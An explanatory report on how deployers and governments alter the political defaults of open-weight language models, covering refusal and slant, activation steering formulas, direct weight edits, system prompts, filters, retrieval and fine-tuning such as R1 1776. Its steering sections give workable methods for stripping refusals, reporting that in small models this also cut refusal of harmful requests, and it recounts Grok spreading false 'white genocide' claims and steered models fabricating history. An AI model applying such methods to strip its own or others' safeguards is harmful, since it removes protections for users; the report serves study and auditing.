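# How deployers and governments change the politics of open-weight AI models, and how to tell

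## What political defaults are, and who can change them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that others can download, run and alter it. Many open-weight models are language models, which produce text, and companies and public bodies build them into chatbots. Users ask these chatbots political questions, such as who owns a disputed island, what a former head of state did in office, or whether a tax is fair. A model's political defaults are the ways it answers such questions when the user has not asked for any viewpoint. The developer sets these defaults during training, partly on purpose and partly by accident. Once the parameters are public, other people can change the defaults too. A political reconfiguration is a deliberate change to the defaults, made after release by someone other than the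 developer.

### From raw text to chatbot

Training a chat model starts with pretraining, in which software runs text from across the internet through the model and compares the model's predictions with the actual text. It then adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called parameters or weights, to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by over 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That expense gives deployers, who run models and offer them to users, good reason to start from somebody else's model.

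A pretrained model can continue a text plausibly but converses poorly, since it may well follow a question with another question. The developer therefore trains it further on example answers, then rewards it for answers that human raters prefer. Political choices enter directly here, because someone has to decide what a good answer about abortion looks like. They also enter earlier, through the text the model learns from. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when the user writes in Simplified Chinese, but not in Traditional Chinese. The paper gives this as an example of censorship that reaches a model indirectly, through its training text, so the Western developers need not have intended it.

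The deployer then turns the model into a product by adding a chat window and perhaps web search or filters that block certain questions or answers. The deployer usually also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and is mostly hidden from the user. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system that OpenAI built around it and several other models. Users interact only with the system, so a strange political answer may come from the model's weights or from anything the deployer added.

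The Safety Report uses "base model" to mean a model that has only been pretrained. Developers who share models use the term more widely, for any published model that someone else builds on, whether or not it has already been trained to chat. The wider sense is the one that matters to an auditor, because most deployers start from a model that already has a full set of political defaults.

### What publishing the weights allows

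A company can offer its model only through an app, let programmers send it requests over the internet, or let customers fine-tune it (train it further, on far less data) while the weights stay on the company's servers. In each case the company can monitor use and withdraw access, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model however they like. They can fine-tune it, remove its safeguards, or add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's internal computation in a chosen direction.

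Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, make the usual distinction that an open-weight release contains the parameters, while an open-source release also contains the code and the training data. Open-source releases are rare, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found no data recipe in any of the sixteen notable open releases it compared. An auditor can therefore run the model and inspect its files, but can seldom trace a political answer back to the training text behind it.

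Publishing a model's weights does not always give everyone permission to use them. In *중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, an article for ZDNet Korea, 김 (2026) checked the licences of open-weight models from the Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax and found that some exclude South Korea from the territories where people may use the models. This restriction is only legal, so the files work as well in South Korea as anywhere else.

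Release is also irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down, but copies survive elsewhere, and the developer cannot correct them. If the developer fixes a misleading answer in a new version, derivatives of the old version (models or services that someone made by altering it) keep the old answer. Auditors benefit from this permanence because the unaltered original usually remains available for comparison.

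### The chain from developer to user

Several parties may handle a model before it reaches users. The developer publishes it, usually on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Someone else may compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and another party may fine-tune the compressed version for a language or a trade. A deployer then picks one of the resulting versions and gives it a product name. Unsloth, a community account, publishes compressed and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranked it as the third-largest source of derivative models on the site.

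An observer can therefore learn little from a product's name about who trained the underlying model. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, the same Hugging Face report found that most open models of over 100 billion parameters released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese ones. Webster judges that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights" at release, so a deployer who adopts one inherits that discipline without reconfiguring anything.

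The clearest national count comes from South Korea. In October 2026 Rockbridge Network Korea, a private think tank, released a study by Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, of the 1,845 derivatives that Korea-linked accounts had put on Hugging Face between January and August. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*, reports that 49.3% had a Chinese base model, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a Korean one. The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. Almost all of the Chinese-based derivatives used Qwen, Alibaba's model family, which accounted for 864 derivatives, or 46.8%. Google's Gemma accounted for 14.7%, Meta's Llama for 13.8%, and the leading Korean family, LG's Exaone, for 9.3%. The study attributed the Chinese models' appeal to their low cost and adaptability.

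These are uploads, which are still far from being products, so the headline of Lee (2026), *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, claims more than the count supports. The study behind the count also surveyed 102 Korean companies, and none reported using Chinese AI services, according to 李 and 唐 (2026), *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*, an article in the Chinese state-owned *Global Times*. Yet 14 of 57 individual developers' code repositories involved Chinese models. An expert the newspaper interviewed said these findings are consistent, because the repositories record what developers try out and the survey records what companies formally buy and deploy. Some companies may also run a downloaded copy of Qwen on their own servers without thinking of that as using a Chinese service.

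A model's origin can be hard to establish even when a government requires it to be home-grown. South Korea has put about 200 billion won (roughly $151 million) into a programme to develop home-grown models. Naver Cloud, one of the contestants, was eliminated in 2026 for using components from Qwen.

The worldwide pattern resembles the Korean one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese base models accounted for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, when Qwen alone accounted for 69%. The report identified derivatives by the Hugging Face tag that records a model's parent, so it missed any without the tag. It also excluded format conversions and models with five downloads or fewer. Totals vary widely with the counting rule. In August 2026, Hugging Face put the number of Qwen derivatives at 151,448, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there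 were more than 300,000.

Most of these models have hardly any users. Of all public models on Hugging Face, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of downloads. A derivative may also have a purpose unrelated to politics, such as summarising medical notes. The figures show how many people are able to change a model's political defaults, but they don't measure how many have done so.

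### Refusal, deflection, slant and omission

Political defaults take four forms, and a deployer can change any of them.

| Form | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Asked about a protest movement, the model replies that it cannot discuss the topic. |
| Deflection | An answer to something else | Asked what share of the budget should go to schools, the model replies that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. |
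| Slant | An answer with one side's facts or framing | Asked who owns a disputed island, the model presents one government's claim as settled. |
| Omission | An answer that lacks an important element | Asked about Joseph Stalin, the model leaves out the accusations of genocide. |

The school example is adapted from *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), and the Stalin example from Noels and colleagues. The forms overlap. Fisher and colleagues note that a model that avoids the budget question by stating the current figure may seem to endorse that figure, so the deflection also acts as a slant. Slant also often comes from omission.

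Researchers often call all of this censorship, but they disagree about what the word covers. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) limits it to refusals caused by a question's political sensitivity, so the study does not cover selective framing. Noels and colleagues count refusals and off-topic replies as "hard" censorship and omissions as "soft". They use the word without implying intent, which they say outsiders often cannot assess. An auditor can apply the four plainer terms without accusing anyone.

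Noels and colleagues also show why a count of refusals is a weak test. They analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models asked, in up to six languages, to describe 2,371 political figures. Only 3.3% were refusals. Models tended to show either hard or soft censorship and rarely both, so a model that almost never refuses may still leave things out. The researchers set aside the 8.8% of replies that did not broadly match the person's Wikipedia page, reasoning that no provider would steer a model towards making things up. That is sensible for their purpose, but it would also have excluded replies with false claims that a deployer had deliberately trained into a model.

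### Why there is no neutral zero point

Fisher and colleagues argue that no politically neutral point exists. If they are right, an auditor cannot prove that an altered model has moved away from neutrality. Moderate views are also a political position. Refusing to answer favours the stronger party. For example, if a model declines every question about a secession movement, the state that holds the territory loses nothing. Even a rule of treating all opinions with tolerance and civility places those values above others.

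Neutrality is also hard to check, whether it means neutral effects or neutral intentions, because nobody can foresee every effect or read intentions with confidence. Fisher and colleagues also point out that training text and human ratings carry their own leanings. And because a language model picks its words partly at random, a model that is balanced on average could still lean one way in any single reply.

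Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose workable approximations, such as presenting every reasonable viewpoint or answering all users alike. A tester can hold a model to such a standard without comparing it to another model. For example, a chatbot fails a test of equal treatment if it writes a campaign speech for one party but refuses the same request for its rival. But somebody has to defend the standard, because people disagree about which viewpoints are reasonable, and giving opposing views equal space can make a claim with little evidence seem more credible.

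Agreement among models does not provide a neutral standard. Noels and colleagues had no independent list of what a description of a politician should contain, so they treated a point as expected when a set share of the models' replies mentioned it, and counted its absence as an omission. This is a reasonable working rule, but its results depend on which models are included. A panel with more models from Moscow or Beijing could produce a different list of expected facts.

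An auditor can establish that a model has changed by putting the same questions to the suspected derivative and to its reference model, the unaltered original, and finding consistent differences in the answers. This works whatever the auditor thinks of either model's politics, and the reference model need not be balanced. A derivative that answers more freely than its Chinese original has changed, as has one that refuses more, but neither result shows which model is fairer.

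### What the judge of a case has to settle

Suppose a ministry offers the public an assistant, the assistant declines to discuss a border dispute, and a journalist asks why. The journalist first has to find out what changed by comparing the assistant with the exact version of the base model. If the base model also declines, the ministry inherited that default. The ministry may still deserve criticism for choosing the model, but that is different from altering it.

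If the original does answer, someone changed it, though not necessarily the ministry. A contractor may have written the system prompt, or the ministry may have downloaded files that a stranger had already fine-tuned. Knowing how the change was made can help identify who made it. Noels and colleagues sort refusals into error messages, canned texts that recur word for word, and refusals that the model composes afresh. They take the first two as signs of a filter around the model and the third as a product of its training. A system prompt affects only the service that uses it, whereas fine-tuning affects everyone who uses a copy of the modified files.

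A deployer's notice to users might name the base model, disclose that the deployer adjusted it, or explain which political answers differ and why. A deployer can name the base model without disclosing the rest. Because a reconfiguration is by definition deliberate, identifying one requires evidence of intent, such as a system prompt, a set of training examples or a contract. Even a large difference in outputs cannot prove intent.

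## Changing a model's politics while it runs

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, repeating a long calculation for each token. Someone who runs the model on their own computers can change the intermediate numbers in that calculation, called activations. Activation steering adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations to push the answers in a chosen direction. The deployer does not retrain the model or give it instructions. Steering requires access to the inside of the running model, which every deployer of an open-weight model has.

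### How a steering vector works

Each layer of a model receives a list of numbers for every token, changes it and passes it to the next layer. A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. The list can represent a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a steering vector moves that point.

To find the direction that corresponds to, say, refusing political questions, a researcher takes four steps:

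1. Collect two contrasting sets of prompts, for example questions about China that the model refuses and questions about China that it answers.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token before the answer begins.
3. Average the activations over each set. This gives two mean vectors, m₁ for the refused prompts and m₂ for the answered ones.
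4. Subtract one mean from the other and divide by the length of the result: v = (m₁ − m₂) / ‖m₁ − m₂‖. The vector v now has length 1, so it records only a direction.

Averaging cancels out much of what is specific to individual prompts and keeps the difference between the two sets. If the sets also differ in some other way, such as subject or tone, v includes that difference too.

When a user then asks a question, the deployer's software replaces the activation h at that layer with

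h′ = h + αv

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. Here v points from answering towards refusing, so a negative α makes refusals less likely.

For a two-dimensional example, let h = (1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h on v, which measures how far h lies in the refusing direction, is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. With α = −1, the update gives h′ = (0.4, 1.2), whose projection is 1.2. This weakens the refusal signal without reversing it. Plain addition shifts h by the same amount for every prompt, so a shift that is too weak for one question may be stronger than needed for another.

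A variant first removes whatever component already lies along v and then adds the push:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + αv

In the example, removing 2.2v = (1.32, 1.76) leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Adding −1 × v gives h′ = (−0.92, −0.56), whose projection is −1. The projection becomes −1 for every prompt, whatever its original value. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) uses this variant, but measures the component from the average activation on borderline prompts instead of from zero. The variant is not always the better choice. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) uses software to select between the two formulas for a model with 80 billion parameters, and the software selected plain addition every time.

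### What it costs

One steering vector for each of 32 layers comes to 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or about 262 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The model's 8 billion parameters take up roughly 16 gigabytes at the same precision, about 61,000 times as much. Steering also adds very little computing time, because it requires only one vector addition per layer, while the model already performs billions of operations for each token.

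Most of the work is finding a vector that does what the deployer wants. For their best vector, García-Ferrero and colleagues used 5,209 prompts, generated five answers to each, and had a second language model judge whether each answer was a refusal. They then searched for the number of layers and the strength that reduced refusals with the least change to ordinary answers. A company that already runs a large model could easily afford this.

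The deployer has to repeat the work for each new base model. Frank (2026) found in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* that directions taken from one model had no meaning in another.

A deployer can also change α from one request to the next. Cyberey and Evans imagine a vendor that steers towards refusal for under-age users and towards compliance for business customers. Two people could get different political answers from the same service even though the model's files had not changed.

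### Moving a model to the left or right

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether American party politics corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. They studied 552 US politicians, the members of the 2019–2021 Congress plus the president. Political scientists have scored each one from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), based on voting records. They prompted three models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, to write a statement by each politician. Kim, Evans and Schein recorded the activations of every attention head, a small unit within a layer, and fitted a linear probe to each head. The probe is a weighted sum of the head's activations that predicts the politician's score.

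In each model, the probe on the best head ranked politicians left out of its training data in nearly the right order, with a correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Probes fitted to randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15. The original probes also predicted the political slant of 400 American news outlets without refitting, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, so they had captured something more general than the scores of particular politicians.

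Kim and colleagues then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, at seven steering strengths and with different numbers of steered heads. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten human raters with mixed party loyalties. The correlation between strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering clearly changed the slant, but the strength setting accounted for only about 15% of the variation between Vicuna's essays. Essays on immigration and abortion shifted most reliably, and those on free speech and trust in science least. Beyond the strongest setting tested, the text became incoherent or incomplete.

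In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in more languages. They used the Political Compass Test, which asks whether the respondent agrees with each of 62 propositions and converts the answers into positions on two scales, economic left–right and social libertarian–authoritarian. They first tested seven models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the surrounding prompt. Larger models usually scored further towards the libertarian left, most strongly in English, while Turkish and Slovenian answers often stayed nearer the centre. A deployer who serves several language groups may therefore start with a model whose political defaults differ by language.

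The steering experiment was much narrower than the survey, testing only Llama-3.1-8B in five languages. Gurgurov and colleagues built their vectors from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English samples and applied them to a quarter of the model's attention heads. In English, steering moved the model's position as intended under all 11 wordings. The same vectors also shifted its position in the other four languages, but the model more often refused or gave an irrelevant answer in those languages.

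| Language | Unusable answers, unsteered | Unusable answers, worst steered setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 19.6 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 37.1 |

These figures are averages per run of the 62-item test. At the worst Romanian setting, the model gave only about 25 usable answers, too few to place it on the compass with confidence. A deployer who tuned and tested the vector only in English would miss this problem.

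A shift on such a test may also fail to carry over to the questions people actually ask. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered a model along directions fitted to the same congressional scores. The directions carried over well to detecting political bias in a text, but less well to simulating how people vote. Liberal and conservative steering also had unequal effects. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that a model's measured political bias depends on the instrument used.

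In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues used a more realistic test, the German Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire, which matches voters with parties. They steered three models with emotion vectors. In Mistral-7B, positive emotions pushed answers on single policies to the left and negative emotions pushed them to the right, but the resulting ranking of parties did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions. The other two models' answers hardly varied. Qwen-2.5-7B gave only one answer on 89% of the statements, and Gemma-2-9B did so on 95%.

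Hollbeck and colleagues' result shows that a deployer can change a model's answers on particular policies without changing which party it matches best. An auditor who looked only at the party match would have missed the change. The study did not use vectors for ideology, which might still change the party ranking.

### Removing political refusals, and adding them

The evidence is stronger for changing whether a model answers at all. García-Ferrero and colleagues at the company Multiverse Computing tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics. Their "refusal rate", scored by a grading model, includes answers that changed the subject, left out the essential information or gave the government's line, as well as plain refusals. They also measured how often the models refused 100 harmful requests that any model should decline.

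| Model | Political refusals, unsteered and steered | Refusals of harmful requests, unsteered and steered |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, with reasoning | 92.4%, 23.8% | 99%, 99% |
| 4 billion parameters, with reasoning | 81.5%, 34.7% | 98%, 78% |
| 4 billion parameters, without reasoning | 89.1%, 32.7% | 99%, 55% |

In the large model, the vector removed most political refusals and left the refusal of harmful requests intact. In the small models, it weakened both. The researchers suspect that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, so a vector that suppresses one kind also suppresses the other. Size may not fully explain the difference, though. Frank compared the direction for political sensitivity with the direction for refusing harmful requests in models from four developers. In three models, the directions were almost perpendicular (a cosine of about 0.05),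 meaning they had almost nothing in common. In the early layers of the fourth, they were almost identical (a cosine of 0.93). A deployer who only wants a more open discussion of politics therefore has to check whether the change has weakened other refusals.

Steering also lowered the large model's score on a set of engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%, while its scores in mathematics and programming dropped by less than two points. The steered refusal rate of 23.8% may be too low. García-Ferrero and colleagues had called 30–40% a reasonable target, because some of the 340 prompts touch on incitement to insurrection or on acts that carry severe legal penalties.

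The same vector with the opposite sign makes the model avoid politics. García-Ferrero and colleagues tested this on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. The unsteered model declined about 25% of them. Steering raised that to nearly 50% with minimal effect on ordinary requests, and to 72% with a modest rise in ordinary refusals. When they pushed for 100%, the model refused most ordinary requests too. The political prompts used to build the vector were about China, so its effect spread to other political subjects. A deployer who wants a chatbot to stay silent on just one border dispute would need something more selective, such as a gate that switches the vector on only for certain prompts.

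García-Ferrero and colleagues argue that removing refusals adds no ideology, because the model then answers from what it learned in training. This is only partly convincing, because their experiment measured refusals but not whether the new answers were true, and training text has its own leanings, as Fisher and colleagues point out.

### DeepSeek's missing reasoning

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Cyberey and Evans found that political training can affect this step. They tested three smaller models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had derived from its reasoning model R1. They asked the models 1,455 questions that researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to object to. The models skipped their reasoning on 60%, 75% and 75% of these questions, compared with 3% or less of harmless ones.

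Refusal phrases appeared in 25%, 32% and 44% of the answers to the sensitive questions, nearly always when the model had skipped its reasoning. But in at least a third of all cases, the model skipped its reasoning and still answered, often taking a position close to the Chinese government's.

The skipping is easy to measure. After the marker that opens the reasoning section, the model produces either a single line break and then reasons, or a blank line and then skips the reasoning. Cyberey and Evans scored each prompt by the difference between the probabilities of these two outcomes. They averaged the model's activations, weighted by these scores, to get a vector for suppressed reasoning. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model against that vector made it much more likely to reason.

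Steering also changed the model's position. Asked about Taiwan's independence, the model at first skipped its reasoning and upheld the principle that there is only one China. At a strength of −0.5, it reasoned normally and described the matter as complex. At −1.5, it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. This is only one example, but it suggests that steering can do more than lift censorship. The person who chose the strength determined which answer the model gave, and there is no better reason to treat one of these answers as the model's real view than another.

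### What replaces a refusal

Once a model stops refusing, it may give accurate information, the official account or something invented. Frank examined which of these happened in three Chinese models and one American model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. He computed a direction for political sensitivity as the difference between the mean activations for 24 politically sensitive questions about China and those for 24 matched questions on other subjects. He then weakened or reversed that direction while the models answered 32 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet.

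Three of the four models answered accurately after the political direction was removed. The fourth gave wrong historical events, with a fabrication rate of 72%. Frank attributes this to how that model stores facts, which he found to be entangled with the mechanism that censors them. Removing unrelated directions, such as those for formality or sentiment, did not have the same effect. The change arguably leaves users of the fourth model worse off, because a refusal would not have misled them.

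Frank used the formula h′ = h − α(h·v)v, in which α = 1 removes the political component exactly. In Qwen3-8B, most refusals persisted at α = 2 and disappeared only at α = 8, and the text began to lose coherence at α = 20. In the earlier example, α = 8 would change the projection from 2.2 to −15.4, which strongly reverses the political component rather than just removing it.

Newer models may have few refusals to remove. Frank reports that within one model family, the refusal rate on sensitive questions fell from 25% to 0% over three generations, while adherence to the Chinese government's narrative rose to the top of a five-point scale. The family is apparently Qwen, the only one in the study with three generations (2.5, 3 and 3.5). Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) likewise found that Qwen3 models frequently produce falsehoods about subjects such as the banned spiritual movement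 Falun Gong. A deployer who adopts Qwen3.5 and wants different politics would have to change the content of its answers. Frank did not test interventions on a Qwen3.5 model, so the study does not show whether a vector can do that.

Most of these studies use language models as graders, which adds some uncertainty. Frank found two to three times as much political evasion with AI graders as with a human rater. García-Ferrero and colleagues used a different grader, but their figures are probably also more reliable for comparing steered and unsteered answers than as exact rates.

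### Vectors that misfire

Finding a direction in a model's activations that separates two sets of prompts proves very little. Frank trained classifiers on 48 prompts, and they perfectly separated political from non-political questions. But they did the same for food and technology, and for randomly shuffled labels, because with thousands of dimensions and so few examples, some direction always fits. The useful evidence comes from shifting the activations along that direction and checking how the model answers new questions.

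Steering that works on average can still fail on many questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes, including political attitudes, and tested them on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the questions they made the intended answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. A steered chatbot is therefore likely to go against its deployer's intention on some questions, so a few answers that lean the wrong way do not prove that nobody steered it.

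Braun and colleagues also found that the activation differences for the individual training examples predict how well a vector will work. It works well when they all point in roughly the same direction, and badly when they scatter. Examples about abortion in the United States may align this way, since the two sides use recognisably different language. Examples of a position that combines high welfare spending with strict immigration rules may not, though none of these studies tested that.

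Steering also changes how a model writes. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 properties of steered and unsteered answers from three models on 11 sets of questions, one of them about LGBTQ rights. Steered answers were significantly more ambiguous in 94% of the comparisons and more contradictory in 91%. They offered less evidence for their claims in 49% of comparisons and more in 33%. A political chatbot's answer is worse if it reaches the desired conclusion with less support, whatever its politics.

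Some of this damage can be repaired. Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector aimed at the affected property. This returned the property to its original level in 78% of the cases they treated and kept the intended change in about 93%. They tried this only where steering had moved a property from one extreme to the other, and a deployer would first have to find those cases. Steering can also affect subjects it wasn't aimed at. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that vectors made from one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects, although those vectors were not political.

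### Which changes are cheap, and which are unproven

The easiest political change is to make a model answer more or fewer political questions. It takes a few thousand prompts and a file smaller than a photograph, and the effect in the best-studied large model was too large to be a product of how the answers were graded. It is therefore plausible when someone claims that a deployer has made a heavily censored model answer freely, or the reverse. But the deployer can tell whether the freer model's answers are true only by checking the facts in them.

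Shifting the political slant of a model's free-text answers on polarised American issues also takes few resources, though the results are uneven. There is less reason to expect this to work elsewhere. Kim and colleagues warn that a single scale from liberal to conservative may describe politics poorly in less polarised countries. A government that wants a chatbot to reflect a national consensus, a religious tradition or a coalition's programme cannot assume that any single direction in the model corresponds to it.

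None of these experiments produced a model that consistently took a party's side across tasks and languages without losing quality. García-Ferrero and colleagues point out that a steering vector can only bring out information already encoded in the model. If a ministry wants its chatbot to give the official reasons for a border claim, and those reasons were missing from the training text, it has to provide them in the instructions or through further training.

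## Prompts, filters and retraining compared

Besides steering, a deployer can change a model's political answers by writing a system prompt, adding a filter, choosing which documents the model searches, editing the weights directly, or training the model further. These methods differ in how much access and money they require, how long the change lasts, how precise it is, and what evidence it leaves.

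### System prompts and the case of Grok

A deployer can write a system prompt in minutes, in ordinary language, without changing the model's files. Running the model with the prompt takes only the extra computing time needed to process some more words. The change takes effect at once and lasts until someone deletes the text. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) points out that when a model's weights are public, whoever hosts it chooses the prompt.

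The best-known examples come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok several times in 2025. xAI both developed Grok and ran the service, so these were changes to its own product and not political reconfigurations. But anyone who hosts an open-weight model can change its instructions in the same way.

In February 2025, Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Elon Musk and President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). In May, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification on 14 May that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according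 to a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change.

The May instruction was also too broad. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes it as applying "even if the query is unrelated". In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its instructions, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word. An instruction to be blunt may therefore bring out abusive text that the model learned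 in training, even if the instruction's author didn't intend this.

A published prompt is weak evidence of what a service actually runs, unless the same process publishes and installs it. xAI attributed the July answers partly to a line that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison found that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which he noted the company updated by hand. Even so, xAI disclosed more than most companies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no disclosure of system prompts for ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta's service.

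### Filters on questions and answers

A filter is separate software that checks the user's question before the model receives it, or the answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind looks for words on a list. Chinese rules require developers to keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Such a filter costs little to run and needs no access to the model. But because it matches words rather than meanings, it may block a historian's question about a massacre along with a campaigner's, and miss both if they misspell the massacre's name.

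A filter is part of the service, so it is absent when someone runs the downloaded model. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* therefore put the same questions to Chinese models downloaded from Hugging Face and to the same models on officially approved services in China. Error messages can also suggest a filter. The research project SpeechMap recorded many from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max and interpreted them as an extra layer of censorship, though errors can also have ordinary technical causes.

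Many deployers now use a small language model as the filter, and that model has its own political defaults. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) tested filters built on Qwen with 496 pairs of requests, each with one request about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. Leybovich did the study for Hirundo, which sells corrections to open-weight models. The filters rated how strongly each request should be restricted, from 0 to 100. A filter from the AI search company Perplexity rated the requests about China 16 points higher on average, and one from vLLM Semantic Router rated them 23.1 points higher. OpenAI's comparable model showed almost no difference. A deployer could therefore introduce a political restriction unintentionally by adding a Qwen-based filter to an American chatbot to block harmful requests.

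### Choosing what the model can read

Before they answer, many chatbots search a collection of documents or the web for passages that match the question. The software adds these passages to the prompt, and the model bases its answer partly on them. This is the obvious method for a ministry that wants its chatbot to explain a border claim, because the ministry can add its legal arguments to the collection in an afternoon and correct them later without retraining the model.

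To change the collection of documents a chatbot searches, a deployer needs control of the search software but not of the weights. The effect is fairly precise, because a document about the border is unlikely to turn up when someone asks about pensions. It lasts until someone changes the collection again. If the chatbot shows its sources, users can see which documents it relied on, but not which ones the deployer left out. A deployer can also use an instruction in the prompt to exclude sources without removing them from the collection, as Grok's behaviour in February 2025 shows.

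Giving a model documents works less well against a trained refusal. A model that declines every question about Tiananmen Square may still decline when the prompt includes an accurate history. Overcoming the refusal more reliably means changing the model's activations or weights.

### Editing the weights directly

A steering vector acts only while the deployer's software adds it. With some arithmetic, a deployer can build a similar change into the model's files. Much of a layer's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, and adding the result Wx to the activations. To stop the layer from writing anything along a direction v of length 1, the deployer replaces W with

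W′ = W − v(vᵀW)

The subtracted part is the component of the output along v. Some steering formulas remove this component again for every token. The deployer repeats the subtraction for every matrix that writes to the activations.

This takes no training, and the computation is short once the deployer has found v. Multiverse Computing advertised its edited 80-billion-parameter Qwen model as having no new parameters, using no training data and showing "identical behavior on non-censored prompts" (*Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release*, 2025). The last claim is doubtful. When the company's own researchers steered a Qwen3 model of that size, its score on engineering questions fell by nine percentage points, although the released version may use different settings.

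A weight edit is permanent in the copy that contains it and carries over to models built on that copy. Unlike steering, it can't vary from one user to the next. Anyone with both versions of the files can find the edit by subtracting one from the other, but can't tell from the differences alone what the editor was trying to do. Interpretic AI, for example, describes the change to its uncensored Qwen only as a "targeted weight edit".

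### Fine-tuning and R1 1776

To fine-tune a model, the deployer needs example prompts with the desired answers, usually thousands of them. The deployer can adjust all the weights or train an adapter, a small set of new weights added to the unchanged originals. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a typical adapter is the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, so the deployer trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

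The best-known political example is R1 1776, which Perplexity made from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and released on 18 February 2025. Human experts first identified about 300 topics that they knew the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a classifier, a program that recognises questions on those topics in many languages, and ran it over user prompts. It kept only questions that the classifier flagged with high confidence and that users had explicitly allowed it to train on, and it removed any containing personal information. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's account of these steps, which produced 40,000 prompts.

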